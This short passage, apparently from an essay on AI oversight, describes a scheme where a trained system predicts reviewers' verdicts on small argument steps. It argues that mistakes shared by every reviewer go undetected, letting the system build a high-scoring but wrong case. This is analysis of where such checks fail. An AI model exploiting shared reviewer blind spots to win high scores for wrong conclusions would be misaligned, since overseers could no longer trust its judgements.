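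The trained system would predict careful reviewers' verdicts on each small step, and the scoring function would turn those verdicts into a judgement about the whole claim. Mistakes that all the reviewers share would be very hard to detect. If every reviewer accepted the assumption that only cattle matter, the system could build a high-scoring case for the third beef campaign and no comparable case against it. The answer would then have the wrong sign even though there was no wiggle room.
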